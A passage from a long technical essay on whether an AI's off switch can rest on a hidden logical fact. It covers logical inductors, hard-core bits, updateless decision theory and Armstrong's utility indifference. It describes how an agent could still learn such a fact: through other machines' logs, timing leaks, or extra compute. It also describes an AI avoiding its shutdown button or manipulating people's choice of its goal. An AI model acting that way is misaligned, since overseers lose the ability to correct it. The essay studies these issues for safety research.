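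Another theorem, provability induction, is more worrying for a designer. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists, and takes 2^n days to run on input n. For each n, the statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. A logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n increases, even though the program won't finish for another 2^n − n days.

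To see why, suppose the price fell below 95 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying one share and waiting for the proof, making at least 5 cents each time. The same reasoning applies to relationships between programs. If a certain result from a fast program always means that a slow program will output 0, the inductor learns to raise its price for 0 whenever the fast program gives that result.

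A designer who draws hidden facts from a family with a learnable pattern can't rely on long calculations to keep them hidden, because the inductor will learn the pattern without doing the calculations. But the theorem applies to an infinite sequence of statements that are easy to write down. It guarantees that the prices will be accurate from some day onwards, with no limit on how late that day is.

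The theory also covers facts with no learnable pattern. Consider a sequence of digits of pi whose positions increase too fast for the inductor to compute the nth digit in the sequence by day n. Suppose half of these digits are even, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subset with a different proportion. Then the inductor's price on day n for the nth digit being even approaches 50 cents as n grows. If sevens are similarly unpredictable, its price for the digit being a 7 approaches 10 cents.

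A designer would want this result, since even a very good guesser would have to treat the digit as a coin toss. But the theorem assumes that the digits have no usable pattern, and the designer needs to know whether that is true. The assumption is also stronger than it may look. Computing the market's prices can take much longer than any single trader is allowed, so any pattern has to be undetectable by the inductor itself, not just by fast programs. If some rule picked out positions where 53% of the digits were even, with no further pattern among them, the price at those positions would approach 53 cents, and the $110 wager would eventually fail there.

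None of these theorems constrains the price of a particular digit on a particular day. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from a single day's mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long learning takes, and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A designer with one hidden fact and a fixed deadline can conclude very little from these results, except that the length of a calculation doesn't by itself prevent a good guess.

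### Predicting pi from its earlier digits

According to one argument, a sufficiently advanced inductor would know the distant digits of pi anyway. The argument concerns a *universal inductor*, which receives no theorems and whose beliefs form a consistent probability distribution at every stage. It learns by conditioning on whatever it is given, here the first k binary digits of pi.

In the limit of unlimited thinking, a universal inductor gives the complete binary expansion of pi some positive probability, because a computer program can generate it. Let P(k) be the probability that it gives to the first k digits before seeing any of them. P(k) can only fall as k grows, but it never reaches zero, so it must level off at some positive value P*. After seeing k digits, the inductor gives the next m digits, all correct, a probability of

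P(k + m) / P(k) ≥ P* / P(k).

The right-hand side approaches 1 as k grows, and it doesn't depend on m. Once the inductor has seen enough digits, it therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to all the others, however distant. If P* is 2^−100, for example, the inductor can give the true next digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, since each such digit at least halves P.

Such an agent would collect every prize from Omega and never pay $100, provided that Omega's prediction doesn't change what the agent knows about pi. It can safely adopt a policy of paying when it knows that the digit is a winning one, because Omega will never ask it to pay, and it refuses when it knows that the digit is a losing one.

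The argument depends on the inductor's limiting probabilities, which no computer reaches in finite time. It also requires a "long enough" initial segment but gives no bound on its length. According to one reply, a logical inductor can't predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and the wager involved only such digits. This seems right for any agent with a deadline. At a finite stage, the inductor's probability for a distant digit may still be close to 1/2, and bringing it near its final value could take as long as computing the digit. The argument therefore shows only that an agent with unlimited computing time would know every digit, which nobody disputed. People have computed more than 300 trillion decimal digits of pi, and nobody has published a rule that uses them to predict later digits better than chance.

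### Bits that no efficient algorithm can guess

For a designer, a *hard-core bit* from cryptography can be a better choice than a digit of pi. A hard-core bit of a one-way function f is a yes-or-no fact about an input x that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm given only f(x) can guess noticeably better than a coin toss. Goldreich and Levin (1989) showed in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions* how to construct one from any one-way function.

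The designer picks two random strings of n binary digits, x and r, and gives the agent f(x) and r. The hard-core bit is

b = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + … + xₙrₙ (mod 2),

which is the parity of the number of places where both strings have a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, for example, both have a 1 only in the third place, so b is 1.

To see why b is hard to guess, suppose an agent could always get it right. If r has a single 1, in place i, then b is the ith digit of x. The agent could therefore find all of x by answering n such questions, which would invert f.

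Now suppose the agent is right for only 90% of strings r. To find the ith digit of x, it can pick r at random and guess b both for r and for r with its ith digit flipped. The true answers differ exactly when the ith digit of x is 1. Both guesses are right at least 80% of the time, so the agent can repeat this with many random strings and take the majority result. This method stops working once the guesses are right only 75% of the time, because at least one of the two guesses can then be wrong half the time. Goldreich and Levin's method works for much weaker guessers. It builds a list of candidates for x one digit at a time and drops the beginnings that fit the guesses badly. The agent can then apply f to each remaining candidate and see which gives the right output.

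An agent has to guess right 11 times out of 21 to refuse the $110 wager, so its rate of right guesses has to exceed its rate of wrong ones by 1/21. Goldreich and Levin's method can recover a given x from guesses this good for that x, using roughly 21² = 441 runs of the guesser in its main stage, apart from factors that depend on the length of x. An agent that could guess well enough to refuse the wager could therefore invert f without much more work.

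This guarantee covers guessing as well as computing, and it is the kind that Rogaway's approach to hash functions suggested for a hidden fact. Goldreich and Levin also cite earlier proofs that particular functions have hard-core bits. One of these functions is squaring modulo a product of two large primes, which is as hard to invert as the product is to factor. A designer could use its hard-core bit as a coin that is about as hard to guess as the product is to factor.

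The details of such proofs matter in practice. An earlier construction by Andrew Yao cut the input into k³ pieces of k bits each and applied f to every piece. If the input is about a million bits long, each piece has only 32 bits, so an agent could invert them all by trying each of the roughly four billion possible pieces once. Goldreich and Levin also object that exhaustive search finds the bit in Yao's method at practical sizes.

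The theorem also depends on one-way functions, and as *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) explains, nobody knows whether they exist. The standard definition requires the bit to be hard to guess only for "all sufficiently large n", so it guarantees nothing about strings of a particular length. Because the theorem is about random inputs, the designer still has to choose x after building the agent. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) gives a stronger version that covers guessers with some precomputed information for each input length, provided f is hard for such algorithms to invert.

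A hard-core bit is a logical coin only if f(x) and r determine it. If several inputs give the same f(x) and some of them give different bits, no calculation can settle which input the designer used, and the agent is missing evidence rather than computing power. *Query complexity lower bounds for local list-decoding and hard-core predicates* (2024) similarly notes that constructing a hard-core bit is interesting only when an adversary with unlimited computing power could predict it. Functions that give a different output for every input avoid the ambiguity. One-way permutations have this property, but *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* notes that assuming they exist is stronger than assuming one-way functions exist.

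So a hard-core bit protects against guessing by agents with limited resources, but the objection still applies to agents that can invert f. The bit works for a wager, which can use any unpredictable bit, but not for an off switch that depends on what people value.

### Reading another computer's answer

An agent can learn even a perfect hard-core bit without computing it if the answer is visible somewhere. TsviBT (2016) points out in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* that ordinary observations can reveal logical facts when the environment contains computers working on related problems. For example, an agent that can't compute the answer may be able to read it from another computer's screen.

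The other machine doesn't have to be working on X itself. TsviBT considers two unrelated hard calculations, Y₁ and Y₂, which each output 0 or 1, and a third fact Z that is 1 when exactly one of them outputs 1. An agent that hasn't done either calculation gives Z a probability of 1/2. Suppose it sees the output of Y₂. By the usual rules of probability, Z still has a probability of 1/2, because Y₁ is as likely to be 0 as 1. But as with the first half of the safe's combination, the remaining work is now easier. The agent can spend all its time on Y₁ instead of dividing it between the two, and in TsviBT's illustration its confidence in the right value of Z rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This would break the $110 wager, though not the $10,000 one.

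A computer can also leak a secret without displaying it. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a machine takes to use a secret key can reveal the key. Whatever computer stores x or checks the agent's bet could leak information in a similar way.

Weak clues add up if they are independent. If each one is right 51% of the time, an agent needs only three more clues for "even" than for "odd" to refuse the $110 wager. To refuse the $10,000 wager, it needs about 115 more, which would typically take nearly 6,000 clues in total. A person would probably never collect that many, but a system that continuously reads other machines' logs might.

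### Time meant for other work

An agent can also learn the hidden fact because someone gave it more time to think about something else. TsviBT describes a program that predicts the results of calculations using a growing store of known results. The program needs more time to consider the store as it grows. But with enough extra time, it could compute the hidden fact directly, even if nothing in the store is relevant to that fact.

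Suppose the hidden calculation takes a million seconds, and the designer allows the agent one second for each item in its store. With a thousand items, the agent has less than 17 minutes, which is too little to finish the calculation. With a million items, it has enough time, even though a designer who checked each new item for clues to the answer would find none.

The agent might still use the time as intended. But if somebody has already paid for the time, the only downside of calculating the fact is that it delays the agent's other work. TsviBT briefly considers restricting which calculations an agent may run, but doubts this would work.

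This is mainly a problem for a robot with an off switch, which has to keep learning about its job and needs more computing time as it learns more.

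## Can the agent choose its policy as if it had never computed the fact?

A designer could build an agent whose decision doesn't change when it learns X. A *logically updateless* agent picks the policy that looks best by its *logical prior*, the probabilities it gives to logical statements before it has worked them out, and keeps to that policy whatever it computes later. If this works, the design doesn't need the agent to be ignorant of X, so premise 1 of the objection is false and it no longer matters how much computation X takes.

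### Choosing by an early prior

Let d be a possible answer and P₀(d) the probability that the logical prior gives it. A policy π specifies what the agent does for each answer it might compute, and U(π, d) is the resulting payoff. The agent chooses

π* = the policy π that maximizes Σ P₀(d) × U(π, d),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. When it later computes d, it does whatever π* prescribes for d. An ordinary agent would replace P₀ with certainty about d and choose again.

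In Omega's wager, P₀ gives each parity a probability of 1/2. Paying when asked therefore has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so π* is to pay. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is even. P₀ hasn't changed, so neither have the expected values, and the agent pays the $100. It would do the same whether the calculation took a century or a microsecond. In Wei Dai's bargain, a paperclip maximizer that follows the rule gives up the universe for the same reason.

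Standard decision theory allows an agent to choose whole policies. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that an "act" in Savage's theorem can be any function from things the agent doesn't control to things it cares about, and a policy is such a function.

Under the rule, the agent can still use its calculations. In a straight bet on the digit, a policy of calculating first does better than guessing, so an updateless agent that can easily calculate the digit will do so and use the result.

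If the human sometimes makes mistakes and calculating U takes little enough computation, the robot does better by computing U and acting on it than by deferring to the human. This is already true by the robot's early prior, so an updateless robot bypasses the human and the off switch just as an ordinary one would. Updatelessness can replace ignorance only where the agent, before doing the calculation, would prefer a policy that doesn't use the result.

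### The argument from writing a successor

The main argument for the rule comes from the weak AI that has to write a program, P, to face Omega. The AI should write P to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes from this that an AI willing to bet on digits of pi will want any program it writes to keep using the AI's present logical probabilities. The AI's later self is in the same position as P, so an AI that isn't already updateless has a reason to rewrite itself to be updateless. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that other theories are a waste of time, since an AI wouldn't keep them for long.

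Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT), in *Open problem*, explains the motive as a change of goals. Before the calculation, the agent is willing to give up dollars in the even case to gain dollars in the odd case. Afterwards, it cares only about dollars in one of the cases. The agent's earlier and later versions behave like two agents with different utility functions, so the earlier one wants to bind the later one.

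The conclusion is still hard to accept, because the agent has to keep giving weight to worlds it has proved impossible and help copies of itself in them. The discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* at least narrows the disagreement. A fixed logical prior is very likely the right choice when deciding what kind of AI to write. It is much harder to say what an agent should do if it already knows the digit and never had the chance to commit.

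### Winning both ways

An agent that will be able to compute the digit seems to do better by paying if the digit is odd and refusing if it is even than by always paying. If the digit is odd, Omega runs the agent's program to see what it would do, the program computes "odd" and pays, and the agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100 and the agent refuses, losing nothing. The average is $5,000. If this is right, the agent has no reason to be updateless or to avoid the calculation.

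The argument assumes that Omega runs the program unchanged. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega instead edits a copy of the program so that it gets the opposite parity. When the digit is odd, the edited copy wrongly concludes that it is even and refuses to pay, so the agent gets no prize.

| Policy | Average if Omega runs the program unchanged | Average if Omega edits the parity |
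|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after computing "odd" | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent may not know which method Omega uses. If it assigns probability s to Omega editing the program, paying only after computing "odd" is worth 5,000(1 − s) dollars. That is more than the $4,950 from always paying only when s is below 1%, so the agent should always pay unless it is more than 99% sure that Omega runs the program unchanged.

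The two sides disagree about what it means to say, when the digit is odd, that the agent *would have paid if the digit had been even*. They don't have to disagree about updatelessness, because an updateless agent would also choose the conditional policy if it knew that Omega ran its program unchanged.

### Predictions about impossible cases

Omega can get an answer by editing the program, but the answer can depend on how the program works. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asks what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit gets 38. A computer that multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so it would still get 39 if that entry in the multiplication table were changed. Nesov replied that the question makes sense only if it refers to a particular place in the system where the value of 3 × 3 is stored.

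Another commenter concluded that Omega's answer has to be more or less arbitrary and depends on Omega's own source code. An agent that knew this code, and expected a large enough prize, would rewrite itself into whatever form led Omega to a favourable prediction. If such wagers are allowed, an agent could have a motive to rewrite itself whatever decision procedure it used. That weakens the argument from writing a successor, which supported updatelessness because an updateless agent was supposed to have no such motive.

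A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed a less arbitrary method, in which Omega believes whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, "the digit is even" is false, and a false statement implies everything. Omega can therefore prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". For an agent that always pays, Omega can give a short proof of payment by tracing the agent's program, while a proof of refusal has to include the calculation of the digit.

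However, a quick way to compute the digit would supply short proofs of both statements. A reply in the thread objected that an agent might then lose the prize merely because the fact was easy to work out. Under this method the difficulty of the computation matters again, but now it affects Omega's prediction instead of the agent's knowledge. The designer still needs a fact that is harder to work out than simple facts about the agent.

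The agent could also doubt its own calculation. If Omega runs an edited copy, an agent that has just computed "even" can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests that it should act as if it didn't know the parity. At even odds, paying is equally likely to earn the real agent $10,000 or cost it $100, so the agent pays. This agent doesn't have to care about impossible worlds. But the reasoning works only if Omega runs such a copy, and it requires the real agent to distrust a calculation it did correctly.

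Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, has a similar gap. It tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of the mathematical function its decision procedure computes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that the agent must suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and they present this as the theory's main open question.

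### How early is early enough?

Even if we know how Omega makes its predictions, somebody still has to choose the prior P₀. If the prior already includes the digit, the agent refuses to pay. If it includes too little, the agent may not understand the wager, or may not even know that 1 + 1 = 2.

Wei Dai asked whether an agent must honour the bargains it would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. The argument from writing a successor implies that it needn't, if the agent and its designer always knew this. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a prior can have some logical facts built in. The agent won't pay Omega in bets on those facts, but this does no harm, because no earlier version of the agent wanted it to pay. The conflict arises only over facts the agent learns later.

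This seems right, but it makes the agent's obligations depend on what it happened to know when it started. Two agents with the same goals, built a year apart, could give Omega different answers about the same digit.

It also matters how Omega chooses the fact. Commenters on *Two Types of Updatelessness* discuss an Omega that asks for $1 and says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. If Omega searches for complicated false statements to offer wagers on, an agent with an ignorant prior will lose money every time. But if Omega's selection process is equally likely to pick true statements, even an agent that immediately sees that the statement is absurd might pay, because it is following a policy that does well on average across all of Omega's offers.

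There is no obvious place to draw the line between knowing too little and knowing too much. The same discussion raises the question of how many primality tests a prior should include for a bet on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 if a number near 10^100 is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. The agent should accept if it gives "prime" a probability above 1/101.

- If P₀ includes only the size of the number, the probability is about 1/230, so the agent refuses.
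- If P₀ also includes the fact that neither 2 nor 3 divides the number, the probability triples to about 1/77, so the agent agrees.
- If P₀ includes the further fact that 7 divides the number, the probability is zero, so the agent refuses.

All three priors belong to an agent that has barely begun to calculate.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests that the choice of prior matters less in some problems than in others. In one problem where it matters less, a predictor that is weaker than the agent fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. An agent that works out the prediction and takes both boxes will find the first one empty. The agent does better *in the situation it is actually in* if it chooses as its earlier self would have wanted, and the post calls such cases "all-upside". Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the agent that pays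 loses money to benefit possible selves it no longer believes in. Whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. The post therefore suggests separate mechanisms, with firm guarantees for all-upside cases and some compromise for mixed ones. Most designs that rely on a logical coin are probably mixed-upside.

A commenter tried to make the mixed case precise with a small model in which the agent searches through short proofs, Omega searches through medium ones, and only a long proof can show which way the coin falls. The agent quickly proves that paying loses $100 if the coin falls one way and gains $10,000 if it falls the other, for a total of $9,900 over the two cases. It finds no proof that refusing does better, so it pays.

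The commenter then noticed that the agent paid for a poor reason: it couldn't work out what would happen if it refused. An agent too weak to settle the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, so it can't rule out that Omega might settle the coin with a medium proof. Omega could then prove that *every* agent would have paid in the impossible case, and would reward them all.

A logical inductor might do better, since it could guess from experience or from cryptography that a coin is hard to compute. The commenter proposed that such an agent think for a short, fixed time, then run the successor program with the highest expected payoff. A good successor would calculate the digit before an ordinary bet on it and would still pay Omega. The reply was that an inductor's early beliefs can be bad enough that it picks a terrible successor, and nobody could say how long the agent should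 think first.

### A hidden bit, and a choice between 5 and 10

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant describes a difficulty he calls "no updatelessness for computations", which remains even if the predictor handles impossible cases perfectly.

In each round, the agent takes either 5 or 10. There is also a bit, b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent has already learned b, but a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful hasn't. If b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus as long as the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if b had been 0. Suppose that the bonus is 100. An agent that always takes the 10 gets 10 per round. An agent that takes the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1 averages

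½ × 5 + ½ × (10 + 100) = 57.5.

An agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each action will learn to take the 10 almost every time. When b is 0, no bonus is available, so the 10 is better. When b is 1, taking the 5 doesn't change what the agent would have done if b had been 0, so the 10 is better again. Occasional random experiments don't help, because taking the 5 never earns more in the round in which the agent tries it. Experiments would work if the agent hadn't yet learned b, because the predictor could foresee them and reward the agent for trying the 5.

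Garrabrant thinks the pattern is common, although the example looks artificial. People who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though refusing hurts them socially, so that others learn nothing from their silence when they do have a secret. In poker, how someone plays a weak hand affects what opponents infer when that player has a strong one.

If b were the result of a coin toss, the updateless rule would solve the problem. The agent would go back to its 50–50 prior, choose the best function from b to an action, and follow it. The obstacle Garrabrant identifies is that a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to. Traders move its prices as they work out the results of calculations, and the effects spread to other statements, so its beliefs can't be separated into fixed starting probabilities and a list of things it has learned.

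### Thin priors

The agent could use the inductor's prices from an earlier day as P₀, but those prices wouldn't reflect whatever else the inductor had learned since, including what various policies would lead to. Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a *thin* logical prior and sets out three requirements for it. It must not absorb new logical facts as the agent computes it more precisely, it must contain enough information about the consequences of policies for the agent to choose between them, and it must let the agent use the results of later calculations.

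These requirements conflict, because finding out what a policy leads to takes calculation, and calculation reveals logical facts. For example, a universal inductor with enough time works out distant binary digits of pi that it was never shown. Once it has calculated that a digit is 0, there is no reasonable way to ask what the inductor would have believed if the result had been 1. With a coin, the agent can return to its prior and condition on the other result.

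Benson-Tilsen contrasts a thin prior with a *small* one, which is a limited set of beliefs that the agent computes once. The agent uses these beliefs to decide which calculations to run next, and the results determine what it does after that. This agent is stable in a rather trivial sense, because it always does whatever seemed best at one early moment. A designer can infer very little from that about how it will behave.

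In Omega's wager, the early agent has to settle only whether P should pay. In general, it would have to write a program that will know far more than it does, and it can't foresee most of what that program will learn. An updateless agent facing only coin tosses has an easier task, because in the usual models it can do all the relevant reasoning at the start and its later selves only have to look up what to do.

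In ordinary probability theory, the standard way to describe a state of belief that contains only the given information is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy. Benson-Tilsen would like an equivalent for the results of calculations. It may not exist, because which prior is good could depend partly on human judgment.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updatelessness replaces one problem with another. If an agent lets its actions depend on a digit of pi, it loses the benefit of Omega's wager, but if it doesn't, it can't use the digit for anything else. An agent that knew the digit would be useful only for answering a quiz show question could plan to compute it then and ignore it everywhere else. But an agent usually can't foresee which facts will help it, or where.

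Soto argues that if the agent learned everything first and then decided which facts to use, that decision would depend on everything it had learned, including the facts it was supposed to disregard. If the decision didn't depend on those facts, the agent would simply be following its early prior.

The problem is most serious between agents that are trying to predict each other. In the game of Chicken, each player wants to be aggressive while the other yields, and both do badly if neither yields. Suppose that being aggressive against a player who yields is worth 5, yielding to an aggressive player is worth 1, and a conflict costs each player 10. Each expects that if it stops to think, the other will commit to aggression first and leave it with 1. If it commits at once, it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will yield, so committing is worth

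0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Both players commit at once, and both lose 10. Soto calls this a *commitment race*. Each player followed the policy that looked best under its early prior, and the prior was wrong. Thinking longer could have corrected it, but each player wanted to avoid thinking about the opponent.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because however much it learns, it still responds as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said that describing agents as "scared" of information had been a caricature. His point was that the agent has to decide in advance whether its actions will depend on a given fact. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and may then fail to coordinate.

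Yudkowsky's point is encouraging for a designer with a logical coin, because it means an agent can know the digit and still pay. Soto questions whether the agent's policy will be any good in situations that its prior describes badly. Both points seem correct. A designer who writes a single wager can make sure the prior describes it accurately, but can't do this for everything else the agent will meet.

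Other commenters questioned whether an agent needs to be updateless. Philosophers describe a *sophisticated* chooser, which predicts what it will want later and makes only plans it will carry out. It wouldn't plan to pay Omega, so it is consistent in the sense that it never breaks a plan. Another commenter replied that such an agent would still change its decision theory if it could do so before learning how the coin had landed.

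One proposed compromise is to be updateless about observations but to update on calculations. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses some wagers on logical facts, although it can make a special commitment if it foresees one. Soto answered that the line between observing and calculating isn't sharp, that other agents may not respect it, and that the agent might have to make its commitments before it had thought enough to choose them well. The compromise may be a sensible way to build an agent, but it doesn't help a designer who relies on a logical coin, because the agent stops paying once it has computed the digit.

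### Agents that update late

An agent can be partly updateless, updating on some facts but not others. Such agents can't always be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, one agent might update on the tenth digit of pi but not the hundredth, and another might do the reverse. Soto doubts that even very capable agents would all end up updating on the same facts.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a reason for not remaining fully updateless. ("UDT" stands for updateless decision theory.) Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of *the same* digit of pi. If the digit had gone the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. By the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. After two years, it has paid more than $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known to be impossible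 since the first week.

A broad prior creates a stranger problem, because worlds the agent can see it isn't in may still affect its choices. Demski imagines an agent that starts out thinking it is equally likely to be on Earth or in a world of lizards. The lizards reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. With one wager on Earth worth $4,950, the agent will refuse to pay Omega if the lizards offer more than that, even when it can see that it is on Earth. If it gave the lizards a probability of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would have the same effect. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but such a prior is likely to contain many possibilities like this. Demski concludes that updateless decision theory solves problems like Omega's wager only if somebody supplies a prior without these interfering possibilities.

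He suggests a remedy called *Eventual Learning*, though he doesn't fully endorse it. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t). Because f(t) increases without limit, the agent eventually updates on every fact. It keeps paying Omega when each wager uses a new digit that it hadn't computed by time f(t), but it stops paying when a wager uses a digit it had computed by then.

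Demski also reports a suggestion that the possible worlds should bargain over the agent's policy. A world in which the digit is even might agree to give up $100 once to help the odd world, but not every week forever. He admits that the idea doesn't yet explain the basic wager. The world that pays gets nothing back, so it has no reason to agree unless the payment is part of a larger deal.

The obvious objection is that an agent that will update later has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski replies that he knows of no theorem showing that an updateless agent wouldn't also rewrite itself. If people can see that an updateless agent has trouble learning, a rational agent with a broad and ignorant prior could see this too, and might rewrite itself to learn more.

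A narrower form of partial updatelessness would let the agent revise its prior only for special reasons. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who first proposed "open-minded" updatelessness gives two such reasons. The agent may become aware of a possibility it had never considered, or it may change its mind about the principles for choosing a prior. Computing a digit of pi doesn't seem to be either, because the agent knew from the start that the digit could be even or odd. Such an agent would presumably still pay Omega every time it was asked.

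Eventual Learning gives the designer a delay instead of a permanent guarantee. If f(t) is always one year before t, an agent that computes the digit today will keep paying for a year and then stop, which is long enough for a wager that Omega settles next month. Faster hardware wouldn't shorten the delay if the designer defined it in calendar time rather than steps of computation.

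## What can replace ignorance that rests on expense?

Making an agent act on last year's beliefs delays its use of new knowledge by only a year. A designer who needs longer could remove the agent's motive for knowing X, or replace X with a chance event that hasn't happened yet. The designer could also make the result of an enormous calculation the agent's goal, so that the agent does better by working it out. A fourth option is to stop trying to hide anything and use logical uncertainty to measure how calculations are related. The test for each option is whether it keeps working, or works better, as the agent's computing power grows.

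### Making an agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person who keeps a finger on a detonator while watching an AI. An AI that meant to misbehave would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to run, it would have no reason to do so.

Armstrong gets this result by adjusting the AI's utility function u. Let X be an event with two outcomes, where X = 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives and X = 0 doesn't. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X, and let M₁ and M₀ be the AI's average utility over those where X is 1 and those where X is 0. The new utility function v equals u in the worlds where X is 0. Where X is 1, it is

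v = u − M₁ + M₀.

If an AI expects a utility of 100 when nothing explodes and 0 when it is blown up, the modified utility v gives it a bonus of 100 for being blown up. Armstrong proves that before X, the event that determines whether the AI is blown up, an AI with utility v is indifferent to how likely each outcome is. Designers can add the bonus without understanding the AI's goals.

The AI has to work out the bonus separately for each history. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of a coin toss that someone the AI dislikes has bet on. If the bonus only made heads and tails equally good before the bet, then after the bet the AI would hope that the person loses.

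*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar correction to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar and earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human check, made on 1% of the audience, finds a mistake. Judging people by their looks earns it about 0.50 per person, but giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. When the robot moves to the bar, the correction subtracts what the robot then expects to earn from drinks. Extra wristbands no longer raise its total, so it goes back to judging by looks and still serves people who have wristbands.

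According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot in the off-switch game defers because it knows that its estimate of U may be wrong. An indifferent agent doesn't need to be uncertain about anything. In a toy simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when someone will press its button, and it still does nothing to hurry or delay the press, though the prediction affects its other actions in a few corner cases. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result by Armstrong that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense, which is why one might replace the other.

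*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) extends the method to changes in an agent's values. The agent pursues one goal before the change and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The method covers only the kinds of change that the programmers prepared the agent to accept. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect indifference to persist even in an agent far more capable than the people controlling it, so the method passes the test for the event that the designer had in mind.

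### What an indifferent agent may still do

An agent that doesn't mind its shutdown button being pressed may still prefer not to have a button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of indifference, in which a bonus makes shutting down worth as much as the AI expects to get once it reaches the state where someone can press the button. Suppose it expects 60 in that state and 100 if it takes a route that avoids the button. The bonus makes shutdown worth only 60, so the AI avoids the button. The same flaw lets it build assistants that have no button.

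An improved version, *causal indifference*, calculates utilities as if something outside the agent's control had set the instruction. According to *Human Control* (2023), the agent then prepares to obey a shutdown instruction and avoids building assistants that would ignore one. The agent still has no incentive to give people the information they need to decide whether to shut it down.

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) describes how an AI could exploit the compensation. People will later give the AI one of two goals, u or v. The AI has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, it can achieve a value of 1 on whichever goal it has been given. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. The compensation makes being given v worth as much as being given u.

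If the AI doesn't influence people's choice, u is worth 0.1 on average when they choose it, so the AI expects 0.1 whichever they choose. But it could arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Then u is always worth 1 when they choose it, the compensation raises v to 1 as well, and the AI expects 1. So the AI gains by manipulating a choice it was supposed to be indifferent to.

Armstrong's remedy scores each action according to the goal that people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action. With an even chance of either choice, leaving people alone is now worth

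½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.325,

and the manipulation is worth 0.3. This AI wants to learn what people would have chosen, but it has no particular desire to preserve the mechanism they use to choose.

The agent also needs a reason to keep the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it, and they suggest making it slightly advantageous to keep. In his 2010 paper, Armstrong warns that a self-improving AI could stay indifferent to X and still defeat the purpose, for example by placing more value on misbehaving in worlds where X never comes up. A more capable agent is more likely to find such workarounds, so how well indifference holds up depends on how completely the designer has anticipated what the agent might do.

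The original formula also requires some ignorance. If the AI works out in advance that X can't be 0, then M₀ is an average over worlds with a total probability of zero, and calculating it requires dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore advises against using "a probabilistic measure of ignorance" for X. A digit of pi would be such a measure, so the formula would fail once the AI computed it.

### Freezing the weights

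For a logical fact, a designer can avoid this problem by writing fixed weights into the utility function. Suppose an act has utility 12 if X is true and −10 if X is false, and abstaining has utility 0. An ordinary agent acts only if it gives X a probability above 10/(12 + 10), or about 45%, so it abstains if it has calculated that X is false.

Now let the utility function give the act a value of

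½ × 12 + ½ × (−10) = 1,

where the halves are constants and have nothing to do with what the agent believes. Abstaining is still worth 0, so the agent acts. It may know that X is false and predict correctly that it will lose 10. Its choice would be the same, because the function that it maximizes doesn't contain its probability for X.

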